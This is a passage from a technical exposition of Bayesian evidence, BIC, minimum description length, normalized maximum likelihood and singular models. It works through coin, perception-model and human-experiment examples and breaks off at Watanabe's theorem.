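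With R = 2 and r = 1 these curvatures are 0.5 and 1.5. The best fit is equally good in both cases, but the evidence is 1.7 times higher when the data lie inside the curve, because more of the arc is nearly as close as the nearest point. The term raises the evidence when a model's fit does not depend on a precise choice of parameters. If the true distribution belongs to the model, r shrinks as the data accumulate, Ĩ approaches J and the term disappears. When the data lie at the centre of the circle, Ĩ is zero and the formula breaks down. This is the simplest example of the non-invertible curvature found in singular models.

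To see how the terms trade off as data arrive, Balasubramanian replaces the data with their long-run average and calls the result the *razor* of a model:

R_N = (1/V) ∫ √det J(θ) exp[−N D(t‖θ)] dθ,

where t is the true distribution. For a coin whose true bias is 0.6, each toss gives the model of unknown bias an advantage of 0.020 nats over the fair-coin model. The complexity terms cost it ½ ln(N/2π) + ln π. The two balance at about 130 tosses, and below that number the razor favours the false but simpler model. With real data the balance comes sooner, near 100 tosses, since a fitted parameter also gains about half a nat on average by following the noise.

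The same competition can occur within one model. Suppose one part of its parameter space comes within 0.01 nats per observation of the truth and another only within 0.02, but the peak in the second part has a hundred times the volume. The second part contributes more to the evidence until 0.01 N exceeds ln 100, at about N = 460 observations, after which the first contributes more. Balasubramanian compares such switches to phase transitions. The expansion around a single best fit fails near them.

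### A ratio of counts

Grouping the three complexity terms gives a form with a simple reading:

p(D) ≈ L(θ̂) × C/V, with C = (2π/N)^(d/2) √(det J / det Ĩ).

V measures all the distributions in the model and C measures those close to the best fit, so C/V is the Occam factor. In *The Use of MDL to Select among Computational Models of Cognition*, Myung, Pitt and colleagues use this ratio to explain that a good model should contain many distinguishable distributions close to the truth but few overall.

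It also removes an ambiguity in counting regions of indistinguishability. The convention κ, which sets the size of a region, cancels within one model but not between models of different dimension. At κ = ½ and N = 100, the coin contains about 16 regions and the three-sided die 200, a ratio of about 13. Setting κ to ⅛ halves the width of every region, which doubles the coin's count and quadruples the die's, so the ratio doubles. If complexity were defined as the number of regions, a small enough κ could therefore make the die look arbitrarily more complex than the coin.

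The evidence contains no κ. The area under the Gaussian peak sets the unit of volume, a cell with sides of √(2π/N), or about 2.5 standard errors, in every direction. Counted in these cells, the coin has 12.5 distributions and the die 100, a ratio of 8. Regions of indistinguishability would give the same counts only if κ were π/4 for a model with one parameter and 1 for a model with two. Since no single error rate works in all dimensions, the comparison between dimensions comes from Bayes' theorem and a normalized prior, and distinguishability determines only the shape of that prior.

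### The Bayesian information criterion

In 1978 the statistician Gideon Schwarz published a criterion that amounts to keeping only the terms that grow with N. If one drops (d/2) ln 2π, ln V and the robustness term, what is left is

ln p(D) ≈ ln L(θ̂) − (d/2) ln N,

the *Bayesian information criterion*, or BIC. Many authors, Myung and colleagues among them, multiply it by −2, so that the best model has the lowest score. It needs no prior, no Fisher information and no integral, and textbooks and reviews still derive it as a standard example, as Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics*, do for engineers. Its usual companion, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), subtracts one nat per parameter whatever the sample size.

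In the test of whether a mean is zero, 100 measurements averaged 2.5 standard errors from zero. The null model has no parameters and the alternative has one, so BIC divides the likelihood ratio of 22.8 by √100, which gives a Bayes factor of 2.28. The exact value was 2.20.

The agreement depends heavily on the prior, which had τ = 1. Dropping the constant terms is equivalent to assuming that the prior density at the best fit is (2π)^(−d/2) √det J. This is the density at the centre of the unit-information prior, which for these measurements also has τ = 1. With τ = 10 the exact Bayes factor is 0.23, but BIC still gives 2.28. More data do not remove this tenfold gap. With 10,000 measurements and the same 2.5 standard errors, BIC gives 0.23 and the exact value for τ = 10 is 0.023. The error in the log evidence stays constant while the log evidence itself grows, so BIC will usually end up selecting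 the model with the highest evidence, but it does not converge to the Bayes factor.

The size of the missing constant depends on the model. For the coin it is ln π − ½ ln 2π, only 0.23 nats, but it can be far larger. When two models have the same number of parameters, their BIC penalties cancel and BIC picks the better fit, so the constant is the only remaining difference in their complexity penalties. *The Stochastic complexity of spin models* (2017) covers a case where such ties are unavoidable: models of n two-valued variables, with any choice of interactions among them. There are 2ⁿ − 1 possible interactions, so five variables already allow 2³¹ models, about two billion. BIC assigns the same penalty to all models with the same number of interactions, and only the volume term can distinguish their complexity.

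The same problem arises in psychology, where a theory may predict only that performance is better in one condition than in another. *Model selection by minimum description length* (2018) points out that neither AIC nor BIC can lower its penalty for such a prediction, which restricts the order of the parameters but leaves their number unchanged. The volume term can, because the restriction reduces the volume of the parameter space. For three coins with unknown biases, requiring the biases to be in one particular order leaves a sixth of the volume and lowers the penalty by 1.8 nats.

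Like the unit-information prior, BIC depends on what counts as an observation. If the 100 measurements become ten averages of ten, BIC divides by √10 and gives a Bayes factor of 7.2. The four-term formula avoids this problem because it includes V, which BIC drops. Grouping the data reduces N tenfold and raises J tenfold, which increases V by exactly enough to cancel the change in N.

The trouble is worst when different observations inform different parameters. If 100 coins with separate biases are each tossed ten times, N is 1,000 and BIC subtracts 3.5 nats per coin, although only ten tosses are relevant to each bias. The four-term formula, with N = 10, subtracts 1.4 nats per coin. Over 100 coins the difference exceeds 200 nats, enough for BIC to reject a correct model in favour of one that gives all the coins the same bias.

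BIC also penalizes a model too heavily when the data barely determine some of its parameters. The earlier five-parameter example of the effective number of parameters had a volume factor of 0.020, a penalty of 3.9 nats. If it took 100 observations to reach those curvatures, BIC would subtract 11.5 nats.

### Where the expansion fails

None of the four terms depends on how one writes the parameters, which is an advantage over the ordinary Laplace approximation. A change of coordinates rescales Ĩ and J by the same factor at the best fit, and V is invariant by construction. In the Laplace approximation, the prior density changes with the coordinates, so the peak moves, and a curve that is nearly Gaussian in one coordinate may be lopsided in another. In *Choice of Basis for Laplace Approximation* (1998), MacKay found that for models whose parameters are probabilities, the approximation can work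 better in something like log-odds than in the probabilities themselves.

The table shows the size of the effect for a coin with a uniform prior, as the ratio of the Laplace approximation to the exact evidence.

| Coordinate | 12 heads in 20 | 0 heads in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability θ | 1.04 | no interior peak |
| Angle φ = 2 arcsin √θ | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| Log-odds | 0.99 | 0.92 |

All three coordinates work for the first sample. When a sample has no heads, the likelihood is highest at θ = 0, the end of the range, where its slope is not zero, so there is no peak in θ to fit a Gaussian around. The other two coordinates still give answers within 10% of the exact value.

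The four-term formula is also inaccurate when the best fit lies on a boundary of the model. With no heads in 20 tosses, the best fit is φ = 0 and the formula gives an evidence of 0.25, twice the exact value of 0.125, because half of the Gaussian lies outside the model. Balasubramanian corrects this by counting only the part of the peak that lies inside. The correction is larger if the data favour a value beyond the boundary. Suppose a mean cannot be negative and the measurements average two standard errors below zero. The best permitted value is zero, and the likelihood falls so quickly away from it that the peak has an effective width of 0.42 standard errors, compared with the usual 2.5. The evidence is then about six times lower than the formula gives, a difference of 1.8 nats.

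Small samples can reverse the order of the penalties. When N is 6 or less, ln(N/2π) is negative, so the dimension term decreases with each added parameter. The reversal can persist to much larger N if a model is thin in some direction. For example, a one-parameter model might be a line of length 5, in units where J is 1, and a two-parameter model might widen it into a strip 0.1 across. With 100 observations, the formula gives the line a penalty of 3.0 nats and the strip only 2.1. The strip's true penalty is also about 3.0, because the strip is only one standard error wide at that sample size. The formula gives the strip the larger penalty only above 628 observations. For this reason, *Model selection by minimum description length* discusses lower bounds on the sample size at which the approximation should be used.

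A large number of parameters can also make the approximation inaccurate. The correction of order 1/N contains products of third derivatives of the log-likelihood, summed over every combination of three parameters. Ten parameters give a thousand combinations, so the correction need not be small even with a thousand observations, although most combinations contribute little in a well-behaved model. In the example of the 100 coins, the error is about 0.025 nats per coin, which is negligible for one coin but adds up to 2.5 nats for all 100.

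Finally, V may be infinite. *An Empirical Study of MDL Model Selection with Infinite Parametric Complexity* compares two one-parameter models of counts, the Poisson and the geometric. Choosing whichever fits better is biased towards the Poisson, but the volume integral that should correct this bias diverges for both models. With the mean μ as the parameter, √J is 1/√μ for the Poisson model and 1/√(μ(1+μ)) for the geometric. The log volumes differ by 0.5 if means up to 10 are allowed, and by 2.0 if means up to 1,000 are allowed. All the remedies tested in the study penalize the Poisson model, but by different amounts.

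### Models of perception with equally many parameters

Mathematical psychology is a good field for testing the volume term, because rival theories there often have the same number of parameters. The best-known example is Stevens's law and Fechner's law, which model the sensation produced by a stimulus of strength x as a x^b and a ln(x + b) respectively, both with Gaussian noise added. According to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, when Fechner's law generated the data, Stevens's law still fitted them better in 67% of trials. AIC and BIC penalize the two laws equally, so they would have picked the wrong one in those trials.

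In 2000 Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt calculated the volumes. Over the parameter ranges they used, ln V is about 3.8 larger for Stevens's law than for Fechner's, so Stevens's law contains about 45 distinguishable distributions for every one in Fechner's. Under the four-term formula, Stevens's law has to make the data about 45 times as probable as Fechner's does before it is preferred, leaving aside any difference in robustness. BIC gives the same penalty for one extra parameter when there are 2,000 data points.

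For both laws √det J is a/σ², where σ² is the noise variance, multiplied by a function of b and the stimuli. The noise level and a shared range for a cancel when the two volumes are compared, so the gap comes from this function. For Stevens's law the function grows roughly as the square of x^b when the stimuli are larger than 1, so most of the volume, and therefore most of the Jeffreys prior's probability, lies near the upper limit of 3 for the exponent. A psychologist might reasonably object to such a prior.

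Myung and colleagues ran fuller simulations with two other pairs of models. In the first, a person hears and sees a stimulus, such as a syllable and the lip movements that go with it, and has to assign it to one of two categories. Let s be the support from the sound for the first category and t the support from the sight, both between 0 and 1. The linear integration model sets the probability of choosing that category at the average, (s + t)/2. The fuzzy logical model of perception sets it at

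s t / (s t + (1−s)(1−t)),

which lets two moderately strong cues add up to near certainty. The second pair consists of theories of categorization. In the generalized context model people compare an object with all the remembered members of each category, and in the prototype model only with a typical one.

They generated data from each model in the pair, fitted both models to the data, and counted how often each criterion selected the model that had produced the data. Their description-length criterion is the four-term formula without the robustness term.

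| Data generated by | N | AIC or BIC correct | Description length correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy logical model | 20 | 100% | 89% |
| Linear integration model | 20 | 49% | 100% |
| Fuzzy logical model | 150 | 100% | 100% |
| Linear integration model | 150 | 83% | 100% |
| Generalized context model | 20 | 98% | 96% |
| Prototype model | 20 | 85% | 93% |
| Generalized context model | 150 | 99% | 99% |
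| Prototype model | 150 | 99% | 99% |

The log volumes in the first pair differ by 8.74, so the fuzzy logical model contains about 6,200 distinguishable distributions for every one in the linear model. It is flexible enough that, in half of the small samples generated by the linear model, it fits better than the linear model itself. In the second pair the log volumes differ by only 0.60, and the criteria differ little. The volume term thus helps most where it is large, but in small samples it also caused the fuzzy logical model to be rejected 11% of the time when that model was true. A larger N does not, in practice, make BIC's omission of volume less important, because the penalty on one additional parameter would reach 8.74 nats only at an N of about 39 million. AIC and BIC recovered at N = 150 because the difference in fit had grown.

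*Theory as data compression* (2026) finds the same pattern in real choices. It fits variants of prospect theory to individual people's choices between gambles. The variants allow for distorted probabilities, a curved value of money, or both. Description length penalizes these models considerably more than AIC or BIC does, and its penalty differs between variants with the same number of parameters. All three criteria assign most people to models with distorted probabilities. Description length assigns the largest share to the variant whose only parameter is the one for probability distortion.

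### Whether people weigh the same terms

Piasini, Liu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam’s razor guides human decision-making*, tested whether people's preference for simple explanations follows the terms of the expansion. Each trial showed two shapes, one above the other, and ten dots. The dots were drawn from a Gaussian centred on a hidden point on one of the shapes, and the participant had to say which shape. Each shape is a statistical model, and the position along it is the parameter.

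The simplest version compares a single point at (0, 0) with a line from (−½, 1) to (½, 1), with noise of variance 1. If the ten dots average (0, ½), the two shapes fit equally well, but the evidence favours the point by 1.4 to 1 because only part of the line is close enough to the dots to explain them. An ideal Bayesian observer therefore chooses the point even when the dots are slightly nearer to the line.

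Piasini and colleagues built four versions of the task. One varied the dimension of the shapes, another their volume, and a third their curvature, which determines robustness. In the fourth, the best fit lay at the end of a line, so they derived a new boundary term to add to the expansion. They preregistered their methods and recruited 202 people online, about 50 for each version. Participants had little opportunity to learn the preference for simplicity during the experiment, because taking complexity into account would improve accuracy by only about 1%, roughly five trials in the whole session, and they got feedback only after each block of 100 trials.

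The researchers fitted each person's choices with a regression on the difference in fit and the difference in each complexity term, and divided each complexity term's weight by the weight on fit. A value of 1 means that the person weighs the term as Bayesian theory prescribes, and 0 means that only the distance to the nearest shape matters. A second experiment showed the same displays to 201 new people but asked which shape was closest to the centre of the dots, a question whose correct answer includes no penalty for complexity. The table gives the average weights with their standard deviations.

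| Term | Which shape produced the dots? | Which shape is closest? |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension | 4.66 ± 0.96 | 2.29 ± 0.41 |
| Robustness | 2.21 ± 0.12 | 2.27 ± 0.15 |
| Boundary | 1.12 ± 0.10 | 0.89 ± 0.10 |
| Volume | 0.23 ± 0.12 | 0.19 ± 0.08 |

All the weights are positive, so people leaned towards the simpler shape in every version, but only the boundary weight is close to 1. People gave dimension more than four times the weight the theory predicts and volume about a quarter of it, and the volume weight is less than two standard deviations from zero in the first experiment. Human choices therefore match the theory much better in the direction of the preferences than in their size. Some of the excess may come from the division, since a person who makes poor use of distance will have inflated ratios. For dimension and robustness, the people whose weights were furthest from 1 tended to be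 those who used distance least.

In the first experiment, people were less accurate the further their weights for dimension and robustness were from 1, with rank correlations of −0.69 and −0.54 respectively. The relation was weak for boundary and volume.

Piasini and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to features that are easier to compute. Anyone can see at a glance that a line has a dimension that a point lacks. To find a model's volume, people must consider the whole model, including the parts far from the data, but to judge robustness and the boundary they need to look only near the best fit. This fits the ordering in the table, although the experiment did not measure how hard each feature is to compute.

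They also trained artificial neural networks on the task, 50 to identify which shape produced the dots and 50 to find the closest shape. Each network received pictures of the two shapes and the coordinates of the dots. The first group ended up with weights on the four terms close to the theoretical ones and was more accurate than the people. The second group gave all four terms a weight near zero. People kept nearly the same preferences under both instructions, apart from a smaller weight on dimension.

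The researchers take this persistence as a sign that people naturally average over the possible positions on a shape because they are uncertain which is nearest. Their simulations rule out random error as an alternative explanation, since errors in seeing the dots would shift choices towards the more complex shape and errors in choosing would not shift them at all. But the persistent preference could equally be a perceptual habit that resembles Bayesian averaging in these displays, and the regression weights alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

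## Description length and the same count of distributions

The volume term in the large-sample evidence came from a prior that gives every distinguishable distribution the same weight. Coding theory produces the same term without starting from a prior. In the coding problem, a sender and a receiver both know the model, but only the sender has seen the data and must transmit it in as short a message as possible.

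### Probabilities as code lengths

A binary code gives each possible data set its own string of zeros and ones. No string may be the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where a message ends. For four outcomes, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 work. This rule limits how many short strings a code can use. Using 0 rules out every longer string that begins with 0, which is half of all longer strings, and in general a string of length L uses up a share 2^(−L). The shares cannot add up to more than one, a rule known as the *Kraft inequality*.

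Code lengths therefore correspond to probabilities. The four strings above use up shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the code has the shortest possible average length if the outcomes have exactly those probabilities. Conversely, any distribution p has a code with lengths −log₂ p(x), rounded up to whole bits. If x is an entire data set, the rounding adds at most one bit, so researchers ignore it and treat −ln p(x) as a length in nats. Using the code for q when the data come from p adds D(p‖q) nats per observation on average.

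Most data cannot be compressed. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* shows, by counting the short strings, that any given code can shorten at most one in a million binary sequences of a given length by more than 20 bits. So a short message is good evidence of a regularity if the code was fixed before the data arrived. Once the data are known, anyone can design a code that sends them as a single 1, which is the coding version of the Sure Thing hypothesis.

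### Stating the parameters first

Each distribution in a model defines a code, so the receiver has to know which code the sender used. In a *two-part code*, the sender first states a parameter value and then sends the data encoded with the distribution at that value. Stating the value more precisely lengthens the first part but shortens the second.

The coin example shows where the best compromise lies. Suppose the two people agree beforehand on a list of values of the coin's angle φ, spaced δ apart. Since φ runs from 0 to π, naming a listed value takes ln(π/δ) nats. The best fit is at most δ/2 from a listed value, and rounding to that value lengthens the second part by at most about Nδ²/8. These are the lengths in nats for 100 tosses.

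| Spacing δ | Values on the list | Naming the value | Largest loss of fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 157 | 5.06 | 0.005 | 5.06 |
| 0.1 | 31 | 3.45 | 0.13 | 3.57 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 3.25 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 4.06 |

Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives δ = 2/√N, which is 0.2 here. This is two standard errors, the same spacing that gave 16 distinguishable coins at κ = ½. A finer spacing would only lengthen the message. With this spacing, the first part grows as ½ ln N for one parameter and (d/2) ln N for d parameters, which is the BIC penalty. If the sender instead stated the exact number of heads, there would be 101 possible counts, so the first part would take ln 101 = 4.62 nats, and its length would grow as ln N.

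The computer scientists Chris Wallace and David Boulton published such codes in 1968, under what became the *minimum message length* principle. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen independently introduced *minimum description length* in 1978. Dowe (2010), writing from Wallace's side, stresses that the message-length papers came first. Wallace's codes have the shortest expected length under a prior that expresses the analyst's beliefs. Rissanen wanted to avoid relying on such beliefs, and his later codes minimize the worst-case excess length over the best fit. His 1978 criterion was the same formula as Schwarz's BIC, published that year, and some authors still treat description length and BIC as the same thing.

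### Normalized maximum likelihood

Two-part codes waste strings because the sender can describe the same data with several parameter values, although the receiver needs only one description. Suppose the agreed list contains nine coins, with θ = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, and 12 of 20 tosses come up heads. Naming the coin with θ = 0.6 takes ln 9 = 2.20 nats and encoding the data takes 13.46, for a total of 15.66. A single code built from the average of the nine distributions takes 14.68 nats, because the average includes contributions from the coins with θ = 0.5 and 0.7, which fit the data almost as well as the best one.

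That average is the Bayesian evidence with a uniform prior on the nine coins. The evidence is a sum of positive terms, and the two-part code with the same prior uses only the largest of them, so the evidence code is never longer. Other one-part codes are possible, which raises the question of which is best.

A natural standard is the length that the best-fitting distribution would give, −ln p(x | θ̂(x)). No code can match it for every data set, because the best-fit probabilities add up to more than one:

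S = Σ p(x | θ̂(x)) > 1,

where the sum covers every data set x that could have occurred. The only exception is a model with a single distribution, for which S = 1. *Normalized maximum likelihood* divides the best-fit probabilities by their sum:

p_NML(x) = p(x | θ̂(x)) / S.

The code length under p_NML exceeds the best-fit length by ln S for every data set. The information theorist Yuri Shtarkov proved in 1987 that no code has a smaller worst-case excess. This is because the probabilities in any other distribution also sum to at most one, so it must give some data set less probability than p_NML does, and its excess for that data set is larger than ln S.

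The quantity ln S is the *parametric complexity* of the model. *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models* (Suzuki, Fukuzawa and Yamanishi, 2024) equivalently defines it as the smallest constant that gives a valid code when added to every best-fit length. Model selection by description length means choosing the model with the smallest −ln p(D | θ̂) + ln S. For 20 tosses of the coin, S is 6.3, so a sequence with 12 heads takes 13.46 + 1.84 = 15.30 nats. The fair coin takes 13.86 nats, which favours it by 4.2 to 1, compared with 3.8 to 1 under the Jeffreys prior.

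### Counting coins exactly

Parametric complexity has a direct interpretation as a count. Take a model with M distributions, θ₁ to θ_M, and sort the possible data sets by which distribution fits them best. The data sets that θ_j fits best contribute to S the total probability that θ_j gives them. This is the chance that data from θ_j will lead the analyst back to θ_j. Therefore

S = Σ P(θ̂ = θ_j | θ_j) = M − Σ P(θ̂ ≠ θ_j | θ_j).

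S equals the number of distributions, M, minus the sum of each distribution's chance of being mistaken for another. As the amount of independent data grows, these chances approach zero and S approaches M.

The same argument applies to the coin, even though its parameter is continuous. With ten tosses, the best fit is always one of eleven biases (0, 0.1 and so on up to 1), so only those eleven coins contribute to S. The table gives the probability that each coin produces the number of heads for which it is the best fit.

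| Bias θ | Chance of correct identification |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.387 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.302 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.267 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.251 |
| 0.5 | 0.246 |

Over all eleven coins these chances add up to 4.66, so ten tosses distinguish fewer than five coins. The large-sample count, V√(N/2π) = √(Nπ/2), gives 3.96. It is too low mainly because it doesn't account for how easily the two coins at the ends can be identified. The gap stays near two thirds as N grows, so the relative error shrinks. With 100 tosses the exact count is 13.2 and the approximation is 12.5.

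Another model of the same tosses fixes the exact number of heads and gives every sequence with that number the same probability. Its distributions are perfectly distinguishable because no sequence can have two different numbers of heads, so S is exactly 11 for ten tosses. *Description length of canonical and microcanonical models* compares pairs like this, in which one model enforces a constraint exactly and the other only on average. The exact model always fits at least as well and is always at least as complex. The looser model gives the shorter description when the highest probability it can give the observed value of the constraint is above the average of that maximum over all possible values. For ten tosses that average is 4.66/11, or 0.42, so the ordinary coin model gives the shorter description only if all ten tosses come out the same.

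### Rissanen's expansion

For a continuous parameter, the sum of identification chances becomes an integral. Let g(θ′ | θ) be the probability density of getting the estimate θ′ when θ is true. Then S = ∫ g(θ | θ) dθ. In large samples the estimate has a Gaussian distribution centred on θ with covariance matrix (NJ)⁻¹, and the height of this Gaussian at its centre is (N/2π)^(d/2) √det J. Integrating over the model gives the formula that Rissanen published in 1996:

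ln S = (d/2) ln(N/2π) + ln V + o(1),

where o(1) stands for an error that vanishes as N grows. These are the dimension and volume terms of the evidence under the Jeffreys prior. The evidence has one more term, robustness, which is always zero at an interior best fit for coins, dice, Poisson counts and the other *exponential families*, a class of models whose likelihood depends on the data only through a few averages. For these models the two criteria become the same as N grows, as long as V is finite and the best fit stays away from the boundary.

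They already nearly agree with ten tosses, except at the boundary. The table gives the excess over the best-fit length, in nats, for three codes.

| Heads in 10 tosses | Normalized maximum likelihood | Evidence, Jeffreys prior | Evidence, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 1.74 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.43 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 1.41 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 1.54 | 1.40 | 1.00 |

The uniform prior does better than the others for balanced samples and much worse when every toss is the same.

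Outside the exponential families, the difference can persist no matter how much data there is. In the earlier example of a model shaped like an arc of a circle, normalized maximum likelihood assigns the same code length to an average one unit inside the arc as to one a unit outside, because the model fits both equally well. The Jeffreys evidence code is 0.35 nats shorter than this for the inside average and 0.20 nats longer for the outside one. Bayesians can regard this as a merit of the evidence, but it is a defect if the aim is to minimize the worst case. Barron, Roos and Watanabe (2014), in *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation*, describe a fix from earlier work that averages over a slightly larger family than the model.

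Calculating S exactly from its definition requires an integral over 200 dimensions for a hundred points in a plane. The integral over θ is far easier, and statisticians used it for years on continuous models without a proof. The proof for coins sorts data sets by their best fit and adds up each group, but with continuous data each group usually has zero volume, so every sum would be zero. Suzuki and colleagues supplied the missing proof in 2024. *Exact Calculation of Normalized Maximum Likelihood Code Length Using Fourier Analysis* (Suzuki and Yamanishi, 2018) had already given another exact method and shown that Rissanen's formula holds under weaker conditions than his. In particular, the Fisher information may go to zero or infinity at the edge of the model.

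Waiting times with an exponential distribution give a simple check. If the mean is restricted to values between a and b, V is ln(b/a) and the exact result is

S = [N^N e^(−N) / (N−1)!] × ln(b/a).

For N = 10, the factor in brackets is 1.251. Rissanen's formula replaces it with √(N/2π) = 1.262, an error of less than 1%.

### Models with infinite complexity

The waiting-time formula also shows the main weakness of the method. If the mean can take any positive value, ln(b/a) is infinite, so S is infinite and no code can keep the excess below a fixed limit for all data. The same happens with the mean of a Gaussian, whose volume is infinite unless its range is limited.

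One remedy is to state the range first. In the tutorial, the sender chooses a bound K from the list 2, 4, 8 and so on, and names the jth entry using 2 log₂ j + 1 bits. The sender then uses normalized maximum likelihood for averages between −K and K. If 100 measurements average 0.25, K is 2, and the excess is 1 bit for the bound plus 4.0 bits for the restricted model. If they average 1,000, K is 1,024 and the excess is 7.6 + 13.0 = 20.6 bits. The excess has no upper limit, but it rises only slightly faster than the logarithm of the average. The scheme favours averages near zero, so measuring from a different origin would give different lengths for the same data.

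A more general remedy is the *luckiness function* v(θ), a non-negative function of the parameters. One replaces the best-fit likelihood with the maximum of p(x | θ) v(θ) over θ, then divides by the sum of these maxima over all data sets. The analyst is "lucky" if the data favour parameters where v is large, because those data get short descriptions. Unlike a prior, v does not have to integrate to one. In Rissanen's formula, ln V becomes ln ∫ v(θ) √det J(θ) dθ, which can be finite even if V is infinite.

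The choice of v brings back the problem of prior width. In the test of whether a mean is zero, if v(θ) = exp(−θ²/2τ²), then p(x | θ) v(θ) is a Gaussian function of θ whose width doesn't depend on the data, so its maximum is proportional to its integral. Normalizing this maximum over x gives exactly the evidence under a Gaussian prior with standard deviation τ, so the outcome of the test depends on τ just as before.

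Grünwald and Roos recommend using the first few observations to set the luckiness function v when the uniform choice gives an infinite complexity. For the Gaussian mean, this reproduces the partial Bayes factor, which depends on which observations come first. They argue that a luckiness function still means something different from a prior, because an analyst may give a large value to a model with few variables, hoping it will predict well from a small sample, while expecting a larger model to do better eventually. *It's MDL Jim, but not as we know it*, a post on the machine-learning blog hunch.net, argues that description length is distinct from Bayesian inference but agrees that practical versions have a subjective component.

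### Whether description length adds anything to the evidence

In comments reproduced in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), MacKay welcomed "the complementary language of bits and description lengths" alongside the language of Occam factors. He considered the coding view useful for teaching, but saw no advantage in it over calculating with probabilities directly. There are good grounds for this position, because every code corresponds to a probability distribution, the evidence code is never longer than the two-part code with the same prior, and Wallace's school describes its own method as Bayesian.

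Grünwald and Roos reply that the Bayesian account of Occam's razor also applies outside Bayesian statistics. Any single distribution that represents a model has a total probability of one to spread over data sets, whether or not it is an average over a prior.

Barron and colleagues give an example in which the best code is not an average of the model's distributions under any prior. The model contains three distributions over three outcomes: (1/2, 1/2, 0), (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (2/7, 3/7, 2/7). Each outcome has a best-fit probability of 1/2, so normalized maximum likelihood gives each outcome 1/3. The only weights on the three distributions that produce these probabilities are −2/3, −2/3 and 7/3. A prior cannot have negative weights, so no Bayesian evidence for this model equals its normalized maximum likelihood.

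For the coin, Barron and colleagues do find positive weights. One solution puts them on N + 1 coins equally spaced in the angle φ, with nearly equal weights except for larger ones at the ends. The optimal code for coins is therefore a Bayesian evidence, but under a prior that changes with the planned number of tosses. A belief about a coin should not depend on how often one intends to toss it, so MacKay's position holds for coins only if one accepts a prior that nobody would state as a belief. The information-maximizing priors of Mattingly and colleagues also depend on the planned amount of data.

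Description length also allows codes that have no obvious Bayesian form. The tutorial considers models fitted by a search that may stop at a local optimum. Such a search fits random data less well than the true best fit would, so the model is less complex in practice. Computing S with the fits that the search finds accounts for this. The tutorial notes that no Bayesian textbook contains anything like this quantity.

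The two approaches differ little numerically for one coin but can differ greatly when the number of parameters grows with the data. Suppose 100 coins with separate biases each land heads five times in ten tosses. The excess is 154 nats for normalized maximum likelihood, 140 for the Jeffreys prior and 100 for the uniform prior. If every toss lands tails, the figures are 154, 174 and 240. *Description length of canonical and microcanonical models* likewise shows that different priors can lead to very different description lengths for large matrices with a separate constraint on each row.

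Supporters also argue that description length suits models known to be false, because a prior over such a model assigns probability one to something the analyst does not believe, whereas a code only has to be short. Yet the tutorial concedes that both methods can choose badly when no distribution in the model is close to the truth. In some classification problems, description length keeps selecting an overly complex model no matter how much data there is.

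## Models whose parameters cannot all be identified

The large-sample formula for the evidence assumes that one parameter value fits best and that the log-likelihood curves downwards from it in every direction. Many common models break this assumption. For example, a mixture of two Gaussians, both with variance 1, has three parameters: the two means and the weight of the first component. If the data come from a single Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the mixture can reproduce that distribution in infinitely many ways. If both means are 0, the weight makes no difference. If one component has weight 0 and the other has mean 0, the mean of the first makes no difference. These solutions form three lines in the parameter space.

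Moving along such a line leaves the distribution unchanged, so the Fisher information in that direction is zero, and so is det J. The Laplace approximation divides by the square root of a determinant that is zero for the same reason, which would make the evidence infinite. MacKay multiplies by the number of peaks when the peaks differ only in their labels, but this does not work for a continuous line.

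Products of parameters cause the same problem. Suppose a model predicts y as abx plus noise. Only the product ab affects the predictions, so a = 2 and b = 3 give the same distribution as a = 1 and b = 6. Models that multiply two matrices have more of this redundancy, as do layered neural networks, where the weights into a unit have no effect if the weights out of it are zero.

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model *regular* if each parameter value gives a different distribution and the Fisher information matrix is always positive definite, and *singular* otherwise. Hidden Markov models, Bayesian networks and mixtures are singular. Watanabe says that a model built to extract hidden structure from data naturally becomes singular.

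### Measuring the volume directly

The evidence does not need a Gaussian peak. Let K(θ) be the relative entropy between the true distribution and the one at θ, minus the lowest value that the model can reach. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of all the parameters with K(θ) ≤ ε. If we replace the data by their long-run average, as in Balasubramanian's razor, the Occam factor is

∫ exp(−N K(θ)) p(θ) dθ = ∫ N exp(−Nε) V(ε) dε.

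The right-hand side is the average of V(ε) when ε has an exponential distribution with mean 1/N. So the Occam factor is roughly V(1/N), and the penalty depends on how fast V(ε) shrinks as ε decreases.

The table gives V for three losses, with a uniform prior on the unit square.

| K(a, b) | Region where K ≤ ε | V at ε = 0.0001 | V at ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | Quarter disc around the corner | 0.00008 | 0.0000008 |
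| a² | Strip along one side | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| a²b² | Neighbourhood of two sides | 0.056 | 0.0079 |

The first loss is regular, and its volume is πε/4. The second does not depend on b, and its volume is √ε. The third is, up to a constant factor, the loss of the model y = abx when x and y are unrelated. Its volume is √ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), which shrinks slightly more slowly than the second because the region runs along two sides of the square and widens at the corner where they meet.

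In general, for small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient* and m is its *multiplicity*. The first loss has λ = 1 and m = 1, the second λ = ½ and m = 1, and the third λ = ½ and m = 2. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold.

With N = 10,000, the exact Occam factors for the three losses are 0.00008, 0.009 and 0.050. BIC gives 0.0001 for all three because each has two parameters. That is about right for the first and 500 times too low for the third.

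### Watanabe's theorem

With real data, the evidence also depends on how well the optimal parameters happen to fit the sample. Let θ₀ be a parameter value that minimizes K, and let L_N(θ) be the average of −ln p(x | θ) over the N observations. Watanabe proved that

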